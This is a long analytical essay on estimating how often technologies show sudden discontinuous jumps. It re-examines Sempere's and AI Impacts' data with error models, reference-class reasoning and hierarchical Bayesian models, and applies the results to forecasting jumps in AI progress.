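The true rate could be from 5% to 40%, a wider range than the 14% to 37% from sampling error alone. None of these error rates seems outlandish for someone judging a field after reading an encyclopaedia article. False positives distort the estimate more than misses do, because most technologies probably had no big jump, and each of those could be wrongly counted as having one. At a false-positive rate of 24%, all twelve big jumps could be errors.

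Label errors also magnify the sampling error, since the formula divides by a number smaller than one. With 10% false positives and 20% misses, the best estimate is 20% and the interval runs from about 5% to 39%. A larger sample would reduce only the sampling error. If Sempere had judged 500 technologies and again labelled 24% of them big, the sampling interval would shrink to about 20–28%, but the table would stay the same.

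His own step from 24% to 8% is a special case of this model. It assumes that he wrongly rated as big 8 of the 46 technologies without a large robust jump, a false-positive rate of 17%, and that he missed none that had one. The second assumption is hard to believe. If one in ten of the 38 technologies he didn't rate as big would pass the strict test, the count would rise by nearly four and the 8% would almost double.

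Some evidence points to errors in both directions. Sempere suspects that his interest in discontinuities makes him see too many, and suggests pooling many people's judgements. Richard Korzekwa, director at AI Impacts, says that penicillin and the Haber process for making ammonia turned out not to be discontinuities under the group's narrow definition. Radar may be another false positive. Sempere counts it because progress was so fast, but he describes several wartime versions, each better than the last, which could equally be a steep trend with no single jump.

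Sempere may have missed some jumps. He writes that chromatography and bladed weapons are "pretty unknown" to him and marks both as probably without a jump, but adds that any of the new types of chromatography could have been one. He also rates the transistor as big and the diesel car as medium in his main table, but reverses these ratings in the table for broad and narrow fields. This is probably a copying slip, and it doesn't change the total of twelve.

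### Waiting times

Sempere also wanted a yearly rate. The average time from the first mention of a technology to its first big jump is 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year, which happens to match AI Impacts' figure. He doesn't trust it, because petroleum, aviation and aluminium have histories going back thousands of years and almost all the jumps came after 1850. So he leaves out printing, whose jump came in 1450, and starts the clock in 1750 or at the beginning of the technology, whichever is later. The eleven remaining waits, in years, are

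{13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152, 163}

The shortest is for PCR and the longest is for the automobile. All of them together add up to 969 years and average 88, which gives about 1.1% a year (1/88).

This rate applies only to technologies that did jump. Ceramics and telephones have no waiting time to put in the average, although people have watched them for a long time without seeing a big jump. Statisticians call such a wait censored, meaning that the observation ended before the event happened. If every technology has the same constant chance of a first jump each year, the standard estimate divides the number of jumps by all the years watched, including the years of technologies that never jumped. Assuming 150 years for each of the other 38 gives

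11/(969 + 38 × 150) = 11/6,669, or about 0.16% a year

The start dates in Sempere's database give a better figure than the assumed 150 years. Counted to 2020 from 1750 or their start date, whichever is later, the 38 technologies total about 8,560 years. Where a start date is missing, the count uses the earliest other date. The rate falls to 11/9,529, or about 0.12% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.06% to 0.2%.

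Sempere multiplies his 10% chance of a large robust jump by 1% a year to get an unconditional figure of 0.1% a year. This agrees with the censored estimate partly by luck, because the censored estimate covers all big jumps and his covers only the large robust ones. The same multiplication for all big jumps gives 24% × 1.1%, or 0.27% a year, about twice the censored estimate. If only four of the jumps are large and robust, counting just those lowers the censored rate to around 0.04–0.06% a year, about half of Sempere's figure.

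The 88-year average wait is weaker evidence of how quickly jumps come than it seems. By 2020, the eleven technologies had been around for an average of 183 years, counting from 1750 at the earliest. If each jump had been equally likely to come at any point in that time, the average wait would have been about 92 years. With a steady 1.1% chance each year, more of the jumps would have come early, and the average wait for those that had happened by 2020 would have been about 58 years. So the observed waits look much more like the result of a low yearly chance over a long period.

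Eleven waits are too few to settle the matter, and two of them aren't independent. Sempere dates both the transistor's jump and radio's to 1957, and attributes radio's to transistors replacing vacuum tubes. He also warns that the yearly chance of a jump may not be constant. There could be a minimum wait after an invention, or the chance could differ between the inventor's generation and later ones.

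### The adjustment for AI

Sempere's general prior is a 10% chance of a jump, at 1% a year if one happens at all. For AI, he raises this to something like a 30% chance of a large robust discontinuity, at maybe 2% a year if there is one. Over ten years, the general prior gives 10% × (1 − 0.99^10), or about 1%, and the adjusted numbers give 30% × (1 − 0.98^10), or about 5.5%. The adjustment therefore affects the result more than anything in the 50 technologies. Sempere says he didn't make it in a principled way, that it draws on his forecasting experience, and that more thought might change it substantially. He adds that one might argue the probabilities hold only while humans do the research.

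The only evidence Sempere offers is that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was "maybe a discontinuity". A critic replied that OpenAI had built GPT-3 to test whether a known scaling law would continue to hold, and that the law held. After looking at the charts, Sempere agreed that GPT-3 didn't seem to be a jump in validation loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text, but he thought it might still be a jump in size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The previous record holder, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had 17 billion and had appeared only a few months earlier.

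In years of progress, though, that leap is small. The largest models had grown about fiftyfold in the two years or so before Turing-NLG, and at that rate GPT-3 was less than a year early. The same critic considered a more extreme case, a secret project that had spent $1 trillion when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. That project would be slightly under four years ahead of the trend in computing power at the time, still short of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum. A 30% chance of a hundred-year jump is hard to defend for a measure growing that fast. The estimate would have to refer to some slower-growing measure, which Sempere doesn't name.

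In a principled version, the forecaster would first name it and the period in which the jump has to happen, then explain how far the evidence about AI should move the prior. Moving from 10% to 30% means moving from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 3 to 7, so the evidence would have to be nearly four times as probable if AI is going to jump as if it isn't. GPT-3 can't provide evidence that strong if it was on trend. The forecaster would have to find other evidence and estimate its strength, without counting the same fact twice.

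The prior needs better labels. Several people could judge the 50 technologies independently, and someone could then apply AI Impacts' full method to a random sample of them. The sample should include some that Sempere marked as "probably not", because checking only the big jumps can't reveal any he missed. He also suggests repeating the exercise with lists from the history of computing, which would make the reference class more similar to AI.

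## Splitting trends by type: 11 of 16 against 0 of 6

A forecaster who wants a reference class more like AI can also look within the 38 trends. AI Impacts sorted the trends by what they measure, and the share with a large discontinuity ranges from 11 of 16 in one type to 0 of 6 in another. These counts include large jumps that Grace didn't judge robust, so the share for all 38 trends is 39% here instead of 32%.

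The types combine two distinctions. The first is what kind of thing is being measured. A technical measure concerns a basic physical parameter, such as the energy of particles in an accelerator, while a product measure concerns something people use, such as a ship. A few measures concern a whole industry or, like deaths from syphilis, society at large.

The second distinction is how much of an activity's purpose the measure captures. A feature is something good that falls well short of the whole purpose. People like large ships, for example, but size isn't the purpose of most shipbuilding. A performance proxy roughly captures the purpose, as cotton ginned per person per day does for cotton gins. A value proxy also accounts for costs, and AI Impacts' examples include the real price of books.

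| Type | Example | Trends | Any jump of 10 years or more | Large jump | Large robust jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | Size of the largest ship | 16 | 13 | 11 (69%) | 10 (63%) |
| Technical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 (38%) | 2 (25%) |
| Product performance proxy | Cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare categories | Total book production | 8 | 1 | 1 (13%) | 0 |
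| All trends | | 38 | 20 | 15 (39%) | 12 (32%) |

The last column comes from matching the table to the separate case studies. Building height, light intensity and book production drop out because their large jumps weren't robust.

The count for performance proxies would be 1 of 6 instead of 0 of 6 if it included two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, that look more than a thousand years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts suspects that it lacks records of earlier gins, and it evidently left these two out of the table.

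### Are the trends exchangeable?

A single rate for all 38 trends makes sense only if the forecaster judges them exchangeable, and the table makes that hard to do. If the 15 trends with a large jump had been picked at random from the 38, the probability that 11 or more of them would be product features is about 1 in 440, and the probability that none of them would be among the six performance proxies is about 1 in 27.

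Those odds are overstated because the trends aren't independent. Nine of the 11 product features with a large jump come from three groups: four measures of height, two of ship size and three of speed across the Atlantic. Merging each group into one leaves at most 10 product features, 5 of them with a large jump. The eight technical features seem to include three accelerator measures and two of slow light, all without a large jump, and merging those leaves 3 of 5. So the gap between product and technical features may come entirely from counting related trends separately. The gap between features of either kind and everything else holds up better, at 14 of 24 against 1 of 14 before merging and 8 of 15 against 1 of at most 14 after merging only the features.

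The types also differ in ways unrelated to how technology advances. The product features include height records going back more than eleven thousand years, which gave them far more time to jump. Grace also warns that people may be better at noticing jumps in some types of trend. If so, the suggestions AI Impacts received would make those types look more prone to jumps than they are.

A significance test can't strictly refute a judgement of exchangeability, because the judgement describes what the forecaster believes. But a forecaster who is certain from the start that type carries no information can never learn otherwise, however lopsided the table gets. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who made exchangeability central to probability theory, also described a weaker judgement called partial exchangeability. Here, the forecaster would be willing to swap one product feature for another,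 or one performance proxy for another, but not a product feature for a performance proxy. They could then reason as if each type had its own unknown rate.

Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, show that you can't tell from the numbers alone which judgement to make. In their example, 50% of treated patients recover and 40% of untreated ones. But among men the figures are 60% and 70%, and among women 20% and 30%, so the treatment looks harmful for both sexes and helpful overall. This happens because most of the treated patients were men, who recover more often anyway. A doctor should use the separate figures. Lindley and Novick then relabel the same numbers as two varieties of a crop, with tall and short plants in place of men and women. In this case the overall comparison is the right one, because a plant's height is partly a result of its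 variety, and a farmer choosing seed doesn't know how tall the plants will grow.

A forecaster can decide whether a measure is a feature or a performance proxy before any jump happens, so it is fair to condition on that. The shape of the trend is more like the height of the plants. Ten trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and Grace reports that all ten had discontinuities, compared with about half of the 20 that kept a consistent shape. But AI Impacts reconsiders the shape as new data points come in, so a jump can itself make a trend look inconsistent, and someone forecasting a new trend can't use a shape it will only take on later.

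### What six trends can show

Conditioning on type uses up data quickly. If the true rate for performance proxies is *p*, six trends in a row are smooth with probability (1 − *p*)^6. The largest rate that still gives this result at least a 5% chance is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%

The one-sided 95% upper bound for 0 of 6 is about 39%, almost the same as the rate for all 38 trends. So on its own, 0 of 6 barely rules out the overall rate it was supposed to replace. With the two doubtful gins included, the bound for 1 of 6 is 58%. It would take 29 smooth trends in a row to bring the upper bound down to 10%.

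The best single estimate for the group with 0 of 6 also depends on the prior. Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives 0.5/7, or 7%, while Beta(1, 1) gives 1/8, or 12.5%. The product features group has more data, with 16 trends, but its 95% interval under Beta(0.5, 0.5) still runs from about 44% to 87%.

Statisticians call this a trade-off between bias and variance. The rate for all 38 trends is fairly stable, but it is systematically wrong for any type that differs from the average. A type's own rate doesn't have that bias, but with only six trends it varies a lot by chance. If the true rate is 15/32 for the other 32 trends and 20% for performance proxies, the typical error (the root mean square) is about 16 percentage points for an estimate from the six alone and 24 for one from all 38. If the true rate for performance proxies is instead 30%, the errors are 19 and 16, so the pooled estimate is more accurate.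 The errors are equal at a true rate of about 27%, well inside the range consistent with six smooth trends. Partial pooling moves each type's rate part of the way towards the common one.

There isn't enough data to replace the types with a regression on everything that could matter, such as the date, the kind of measure, the amount of effort and whether the trend concerns the size of an object. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten positive cases per feature, so 15 trends with a large jump would support one or two features. Four yes-or-no features would already divide the 38 trends into 16 groups, with an average of 2.4 in each. An ordinary logistic regression would also fail on the performance proxies, because the best fit to a group with no jumps is a probability of exactly zero.

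### Where AI goes in the table

Under AI Impacts' definitions, whether a benchmark score is a feature or a performance proxy depends on what the people doing the work are trying to achieve. For a team that enters an image-labelling contest, the error rate is roughly the goal. For a company that wants to build a generally useful system, a good score on any one test is desirable but falls far short of covering the goal, so the score is a feature. A broad index of many tests would be closer to a performance proxy, and a measure of what a system can do per dollar would be a value proxy. The number of parameters in a model seems to be a product feature, much like the tonnage of a ship.

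If the score is a product feature, the reference class has a jump rate of 69%, or 63% for large robust jumps. If it's a performance proxy, the observed rate is zero and the estimate is around 10%, though this is very uncertain. Grace also reports no jumps in the three value proxies, but adds that they were particularly hard to measure, so a jump was more likely to be missed.

The boundary is also blurry in the historical data. AI Impacts evidently treats the three Atlantic speeds as features, but one could argue that the telegraph cable's whole purpose was to get a short message across quickly. Reclassifying that one trend as a performance proxy changes the proxy count from 0 of 6 to 1 of 7. Reclassifying all three changes it to 3 of 9, or 33%, against 8 of 13 for product features, and most of the contrast disappears.

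For someone worried about the consequences of AI, measures of performance or value are probably more relevant. A jump in the size of the largest model matters much less if what models can do keeps improving smoothly. This favors the lower rate because of what it measures, but that rate still rests on only six trends.

The two AI trends in the collection add little evidence, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the largest jump is four years, in 2008, when the rating list introduced faster hardware and a strong new program, Rybka 3, at about the same time. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* covers AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every earlier entry had mislabelled at least 25%. That put it three years ahead of the trend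 by raw error rate, four by the logarithm of the error rate and six by its reciprocal.

The contest had run for only two years before AlexNet, so there was hardly a trend to depart from. The raw error rate also can't fall below zero. At the pace implied by AlexNet's three-year lead, a program that made no mistakes would have been only about ten years ahead. A large discontinuity was therefore impossible on that scale, and we can't learn anything about AI from not finding one.

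Even if we take both trends at face value, 0 of 2 gives an upper bound of 78% on the rate of large jumps (1 − 0.05^(1/2)). If 39% of AI trends had a large jump, two independent trends would both be smooth 37% of the time. At the product-feature rate of 69%, both would be smooth about 10% of the time, so the pair is some evidence against putting AI among the product features. Both measures also look like performance proxies. If AI Impacts included them in the six, a forecaster who has already used the 0 of 6 can't count them again as separate evidence.

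### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. A case belongs to many classes at once, the frequency of the event differs between them, and nothing about the case determines which frequency is its probability. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that all the leading accounts of probability face this problem. People often raise it against frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies, but a forecaster who thinks of probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which frequencies should guide that belief.

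Hájek responds by treating conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, a jump has one probability given that the trend is a product feature and another given that it is a performance proxy, and neither has to be *the* probability of a jump. This clarifies what the numbers mean, but a forecaster still has to decide which one to act on.

One practical reply is to defend a class by how well it predicts. Edward Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, discusses trials, where each side picks the class that suits it. A class defined by everything known about a plaintiff contains only that plaintiff, so it provides no statistics. Cheng compares choosing a class to fitting a curve. A class that is too narrow fits noise, like a curve drawn through every data point, and predicts new cases badly, while one that is too broad misses real differences. Statisticians have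 criteria for balancing these two errors, and a court needs only to decide which of two proposed classes is better, rather than find the best possible one.

One such criterion is Akaike's (AIC), which equals 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of estimated rates and *L* is the probability that those rates give to the observed jumps. Lower is better, so an extra rate is worth adding only if it raises ln *L* by more than 1. The table below applies AIC to the 38 trends, counting all large jumps.

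| Split | Rates estimated | AIC | Rate for a product feature | Rate for a performance proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 53.0 | 39% | 39% |
| Product features against the rest | 2 | 44.7 | 69% | 18% |
| All features against the rest | 2 | 43.8 | 58% | 7% |
| Four types | 4 | 44.5 | 69% | 0% |

The single rate clearly has the worst AIC score. The three splits score within one point of each other, although their rates for a performance proxy range from 0% to 18%. AIC therefore supports splitting the trends by type but can't settle which split to use. It also treats related trends as independent, so the case for splitting is weaker than the scores suggest.

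Another weakness is that the splits came from the data themselves. *Simplicity and the sub-family problem for model selection* argues that such criteria can't correct for overfitting when people design the candidate models after seeing the data, or try many models without good reason. Grace lists eight conditions under which jumps seemed more common, all of them noticed in these same 38 trends. The last, the involvement of the *Great Eastern*'s engineer, Brunel, is presumably a joke, but it would fit the data quite well. The distinction between features and performance proxies at least has a rationale, since people probably work harder and more steadily on what they mainly care about.

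James Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, thinks Cheng's approach is workable but proposes something simpler. The first step is to find the relevant features, which correlate with the outcome and don't merely repeat each other. The right class is then the set of cases that share all of these features with the new case. If that set is too small, one has to use wider classes that share only some of the features, and those may give different probabilities. Franklin borrows an example in which 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and Jones is a Texan philosopher. Franklin says there is no accepted solution to this problem.

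The size of the largest AI model is a case like Jones. It is a product feature, like ship size, and 69% of the trends in that class had a large jump. It is also a trend in AI, like chess and ImageNet, neither of which had one. No trend in the collection is both a product feature and a trend in AI.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, explain why an insurer can handle this problem more easily than someone making a single forecast. If two models give very different death rates for many customers, the insurer can check both against what happened to those customers. At least one model will turn out to be wrong and can be improved. With a single individual, there's no such group to check. A forecaster of AI takeoff also has only one case, but they could first test their reference classes on other technologies by using the rival splits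 to predict jumps in a fresh sample of trends.

### Features that would explain a jump

A feature is a better basis for a class if we can explain how it would cause jumps. The ten events suggest several such features, but nuclear weapons had almost all of them. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, which releases far more energy than chemical reactions do. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably a sharp rise in spending on explosives research. By the time anyone understood that such a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. And a chain reaction has a threshold, because it needs a critical mass of material. Grace lists all four features as possibly relevant, but we can't tell from one case which of them mattered.

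A big change in basic science can't be enough by itself to produce a jump. Grace notes that the superconductor record also followed such a change, and from a quick look at a list of discoveries she counts about 70 of similar importance in the twentieth century. Only two of her ten events followed one. Most of the 70 probably gave nobody a new capability, so 2 in 70 is too low a rate. But penicillin did, and AI Impacts found no jump in syphilis deaths or cases when it arrived.

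A lack of earlier effort is another plausible cause of jumps. If few people have tried to increase a measure, the first to try may find a lot of easy progress, as perhaps happened with the Paris Gun. Grace asks whether trends jump less when more effort goes directly into them, and leaves the question open. The question matters for AI because the field already attracts a lot of research effort, which became one of the points in a 2021 dispute between forecasters.

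These explanations all start from jumps, but calculating a rate also requires counting the trends that didn't jump. For example, the flight and the ICBM both crossed thresholds, and they account for large robust jumps in two trends, passenger travel and military payloads. If one of the 26 trends without such a jump had a similar threshold, then 2 in 3 trends with thresholds jumped. If five did, the rate was 2 in 7, which is below the overall 32%. AI Impacts didn't sort the trends by whether they had a threshold.

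Still, the two Atlantic cases show how a threshold produces a large jump. Alcock and Brown crossed at 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners. This was a jump of 351 years, which implies that the ships' record had been rising by only about 0.2 knots a year. Aircraft speeds had meanwhile risen from about 26 knots in 1903 to 106 in 1919, or roughly 5 knots a year, but aircraft could not enter the record until they had the range to cross the Atlantic.

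Without that requirement, aircraft would have passed the ships gradually instead of in one large jump. Even so, a gain of 5 knots in one year is more than 20 years of progress at the ships' pace, so the first few annual gains would have been moderate discontinuities, until researchers recognised a faster trend.

With the ICBM, the speed follows from the distance. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at the angle that needs the least speed covers a distance *R* at an average ground speed of

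√(*gR*/2)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For the 1,600 miles or so of the shortest Atlantic crossing, this comes to about 6,900 knots, which agrees with Grace's figure of roughly 7,000. The propeller aircraft behind the previous jump in AI Impacts' trend, in 1945, flew at 288 knots, and even the jets of the 1950s were nowhere near 6,900.

Since rockets were also improving faster than aircraft, the main thing left to predict was when a rocket would have enough range. An equivalent case in AI would be a record that excludes some kind of system until it meets a separate requirement, such as working without supervision, while the system improves quickly on the recorded measure.

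## A hierarchical model of the same 38 trends

A hierarchical model is a compromise between using one rate for all 38 trends and estimating each type's rate from its own record alone. It gives each type its own rate of jumps but assumes the rates come from a common distribution, so the other types influence the estimate for the six performance proxies without determining it.

Neither AI Impacts nor Sempere fit a model of this kind. The estimates below are new calculations from AI Impacts' counts of trends with at least one large jump, whether or not the jump was robust.

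### How the model works

Suppose that type *j* has *n*_*j* trends, that *y*_*j* of them had a large jump, and that *θ*_*j* is the unknown rate for the type. The model has two lines, in which "~" means "is drawn from":

*y*_*j* ~ Binomial(*n*_*j*, *θ*_*j*)

*θ*_*j* ~ Beta(*μκ*, (1 − *μ*)*κ*)

The first line gives every trend of a type the same independent chance of a jump. The second describes how the rates differ between types. Their average is *μ*, and the concentration *κ* controls how tightly they cluster around it. The standard deviation of the rates is

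√(*μ*(1 − *μ*)/(*κ* + 1))

With *μ* at 39%, the share for all 38 trends, this is 28 percentage points at *κ* = 2, 15 at *κ* = 10 and 5 at *κ* = 100.

The second line works as a prior for each type, and the trends of that type update it in the usual way for a Beta distribution. Adding *y*_*j* trends with a jump and *n*_*j* − *y*_*j* without gives a posterior with mean

(*y*_*j* + *μκ*)/(*n*_*j* + *κ*)

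The common rate *μ* gets a weight of *κ*/(*n*_*j* + *κ*), as if the forecaster had added *κ* imaginary trends, jumping at the common rate, to every type. If *κ* is zero, each type keeps its own rate (no pooling), and as *κ* grows, every type's estimate approaches *μ* (complete pooling). In between, the estimates for types with fewer trends move a larger fraction of the way toward *μ*. At *κ* = 10, the estimate for the 16 product features puts 62% of its weight on their own rate, compared with 38% for the six performance proxies.

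| Type | Trends with a large jump | No pooling | *κ* = 2 | *κ* = 10 | *κ* = 100 | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 11 of 16 | 69% | 65% | 57% | 43% | 39% |
| Technical feature | 3 of 8 | 38% | 38% | 38% | 39% | 39% |
| Product performance proxy | 0 of 6 | 0% | 10% | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| Rare categories | 1 of 8 | 13% | 18% | 27% | 37% | 39% |

The estimate for technical features barely changes, because their own rate is already close to the average. The estimate for performance proxies ranges from 10% to 37% depending on *κ*, so a forecaster using it needs a way to choose *κ*.

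The last row combines measures of whole industries, of society and of value for convenience, though they aren't really one type. Without this group, the model would have only three types from which to estimate how much types differ.

### How well four types determine *κ*

The obvious way to choose *κ* is to ask which values make the observed counts most probable. Take the performance proxies. If every type had the same rate of 39%, the chance of six smooth trends in a row would be 0.61^6, or 5.2%. If the rates differ, a first smooth trend is a sign that the type has a low rate, so the next trend is more likely to be smooth as well. At *κ* = 2, the chance of six in a row is

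(1.22/2) × (2.22/3) × (3.22/4) × (4.22/5) × (5.22/6) × (6.22/7), or about 24%

For any count, the general formula is

P(*y*_*j*) = C(*n*_*j*, *y*_*j*) × B(*y*_*j* + *μκ*, *n*_*j* − *y*_*j* + (1 − *μ*)*κ*)/B(*μκ*, (1 − *μ*)*κ*)

where C counts the ways to choose which trends jumped and B is the beta function, the constant that makes a Beta distribution add up to 1. The table gives the results for the four types.

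| Observed count | Probability at *κ* = 2 | At *κ* = 10 | With equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of 16 product features | 4.6% | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| 3 of 8 technical features | 11.4% | 20.8% | 28.1% |
| 0 of 6 performance proxies | 23.7% | 9.9% | 5.2% |
| 1 of 8 in rare categories | 14.8% | 13.8% | 9.8% |

Multiplying down each column shows that the data favour *κ* = 2 over equal rates by about 11 to 1, but over *κ* = 10 by only 1.6 to 1. The technical features favour equal rates, though, because equal rates would tend to produce a count so close to the average. The likelihood is highest near *κ* = 3 and stays above half that maximum for every value from 1 to 10. Over this range, the estimate for performance proxies goes from 6% to 24%.

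Even the 11 to 1 ratio is fragile, because it treats related trends as independent. If we merge the related features as before, leaving 5 of 10 product features and 3 of 5 technical ones, the average rate falls to 31% and *κ* = 2 beats equal rates by only 1.5 to 1. *κ* = 10 then does slightly better than *κ* = 2. Counting only robust jumps, without merging, instead favours *κ* = 2 by 3.3 to 1 over *κ* = 10 and by 40 to 1 over equal rates, but those counts include the same duplicates. So the evidence that types differ at all depends heavily on whether related trends count as separate evidence.

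### Priors for the difference between types

When the data constrain *κ* this weakly, the forecaster's prior for it largely determines the answer. Statisticians know this problem well from studies with few groups. Gelman (2006) addresses the same difficulty in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, using normal distributions instead of Beta ones and the standard deviation between groups instead of *κ*.

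Gelman's main example is a set of experiments on test coaching in eight schools. He first gives the standard deviation between schools a uniform prior, which treats all values as equally likely, and gets sensible results. When he keeps only the first three schools, the same prior produces a long tail of implausibly large values, and the model pools the schools' estimates too little. A half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and falls off gradually, solves most of this because it discourages huge values without excluding them. Gelman recommends starting with the uniform prior unless there are fewer than about five groups, and AI Impacts' data have four types, just below that threshold.

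Polson and Scott, in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue for the half-Cauchy as a default, at least where the prior has to be a proper probability distribution. The choice of prior matters a little less in the Beta model than in Gelman's because the standard deviation is bounded. With an average rate of 39%, it can't exceed 49 points, the value it would have if every type either always jumped or never did.

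The next table applies four priors to the same counts, again with *μ* held at 39%. The half-normal in the third row is the right half of a bell curve, and it falls off much faster than the half-Cauchy.

| Prior | Product feature | Performance proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the standard deviation, from 0 to 49 points | 62% | 15% |
| Half-Cauchy on the standard deviation, scale 20 points, cut off at 49 | 60% | 19% |
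| Half-normal on the standard deviation, scale 10 points | 54% | 27% |
| Uniform on *κ*, from 0 to 1,000 | 43% | 36% |

The last prior puts 90% of its weight on values of *κ* above 100, where the types are almost identical, although it sounds as neutral as the first. Raising the upper limit would put even more weight there. The likelihood never drops to zero as *κ* grows, because equal rates still have about a twelfth of the maximum likelihood, so a high enough limit leads to complete pooling whatever the counts. Gelman makes the corresponding point that no data can rule out a standard deviation of zero in his model. He shows that a popular "noninformative" prior concentrates near zero and largely determines the result for the eight schools.

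In *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) discuss medical meta-analyses, with examples that each combine the results of two to five studies. They warn that with so few studies, the posterior may closely resemble the prior, so an analyst must be able to defend the prior openly. They suggest working out what each value of the standard deviation implies and asking whether it is believable. Here, *κ* = 2 implies that 95% of all types have rates between about 1% and 94%, while a standard deviation of 10 points implies a range of roughly 20% to 59%. Someone who finds the first range too wide and the second too narrow should put most of their prior between the two corresponding standard deviations.

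Röver and colleagues also describe a quantity that happens to give *κ* a concrete meaning. Because studies differ, even unlimited data from unlimited earlier studies would tell us only a limited amount about a new one. Measured in additional patients, that limit is the variance within a study divided by the variance between studies. For example, if the standard deviation between studies is a quarter of the one within them, the earlier studies are worth at most 16 additional patients. In the Beta model, the same ratio is exactly *κ*.

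So the forecaster can choose *κ* by asking how many trends of a new type they would need to see before giving them as much weight as perfect knowledge of every other type. A hundred seems far too many for types as different as the size of ships and the cost of books. But it seems hard to argue confidently for 3 over 10, and that choice alone moves the estimate for performance proxies from 13% to 24%.

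### Three forecasts and their intervals

So far *μ* has been fixed at 39%, which is a shortcut. That figure comes from the same 38 trends that the model then uses again, and product features influence it more because there are more of them. The next table treats *μ* as unknown, with a uniform prior, and gives the posterior mean and 95% interval for three kinds of forecast. The intervals are for the rate of jumps.

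| Forecast | *κ* = 2 | *κ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all types | 35% (12–63%) | 34% (15–56%) |
| New trend of a known type: product feature | 65% (42–84%) | 56% (35–75%) |
| New trend of a known type: performance proxy | 9% (0–36%) | 21% (4–48%) |
| New trend of a new type | 35% (0–95%) | 34% (6–71%) |

The first row is less certain than the original count would suggest. If all 38 trends shared one rate, 15 jumps would give an interval of about 25% to 55%. But the hierarchical model estimates the average over types from only four types, however many trends each has. Adding another hundred product features would make the estimated rate for product features much more precise but would only slightly improve the estimate of the average.

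A forecaster can use a known type's own trends but has none for a new type, and even knowing *μ* exactly wouldn't show whether the new type resembled ship size or cotton gins. The last row therefore includes both the uncertainty about the average and the differences between types, so it is the widest in each column. *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling of Noisy Gamma Processes* (2024), a study of how equipment wears out, similarly predicts failure time much more precisely for a unit with its own record than for a new unit.

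Medical researchers often report only the first kind of forecast. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, criticise this and argue that a forecast for a new study is potentially the most relevant result. One of their examples combines 14 studies of how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks. On average, they did worse than healthy people by 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.55. For the true difference in a new study, the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.84. People with eating disorders almost certainly do worse on average, but there is about a 5% chance that the true difference in a new study goes in the other direction.

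Higgins and colleagues also propose a simple formula for such an interval:

estimated average ± *t* × √(variance between groups + squared standard error of the average)

Here *t* comes from Student's *t*-distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are groups. With many groups it is close to 1.96, but with four it is 4.30. For the four types of trend, the formula gives an interval that extends below 0% and above 100%, so it doesn't rule out any possible rate. The Beta model at least keeps the rates between 0% and 100%.

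An interval estimated from so few groups may also cover much more or much less than its stated percentage, and someone with only that interval can't tell which. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) simulated meta-analyses of between 3 and 100 studies. In one scenario with five studies that differed a lot, one method's 95% intervals contained 95% of true effects on average, but about 60% of the intervals contained more than 99%, and a small number contained only 20% to 60%.

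For a single yes-or-no forecast, however, only the mean matters. A trend of a new type has about a 35% chance of a large jump at either value of *κ*, even though the intervals are very different. The width of the interval affects how much a forecaster should revise their estimate after each new trend. If they start at 39% and *κ* = 2, seeing one smooth trend of the new type lowers their estimate for the next to 26%, while seeing a jump raises it to 59%. At *κ* = 10 the estimates are 35% and 45%. At *κ* = 100 a smooth trend hardly changes the estimate, and a jump raises it to just under 40%.

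The forecaster must also decide whether the common distribution applies to a new type. Hoffreumon and Labhard (2022), in *Cross-country cross-technology digitalisation*, made this decision for a hierarchical model of how 14 digital technologies spread through 30 countries. To estimate how fast a completely unknown technology will spread, they treat it as some combination of the earlier ones. They don't do this for the share of people who eventually adopt it, because they see no reason why every technology should benefit a similar share of the population. For that share, they start with a vague prior so that the data dominate the estimate early on. A forecaster could likewise use AI Impacts' trends to estimate some features of a new trend but not others.

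### A model for jumps per year

The Beta model still counts a trend with two years of data as a full trend, just like one with eleven thousand. A gamma-Poisson model handles this by giving each trend a yearly rate. If trend *i* had *c*_*i* jumps in *t*_*i* years, then

*c*_*i* ~ Poisson(*λ*_*i* × *t*_*i*)

*λ*_*i* ~ Gamma(*α*, *β*)

The first line says that jumps arrive at random at a constant rate *λ*_*i*. The gamma distribution in the second line covers all positive rates and has a mean of *α*/*β*. After seeing the data, the estimate for a trend is

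(*c*_*i* + *α*)/(*t*_*i* + *β*)

so the prior acts like *α* earlier jumps in *β* earlier years. Engineers use the same model for equipment failures, and *A reliability data aggregation method for fusion-oriented research facilities* (2026) adopts it to combine incomplete failure data from different sources.

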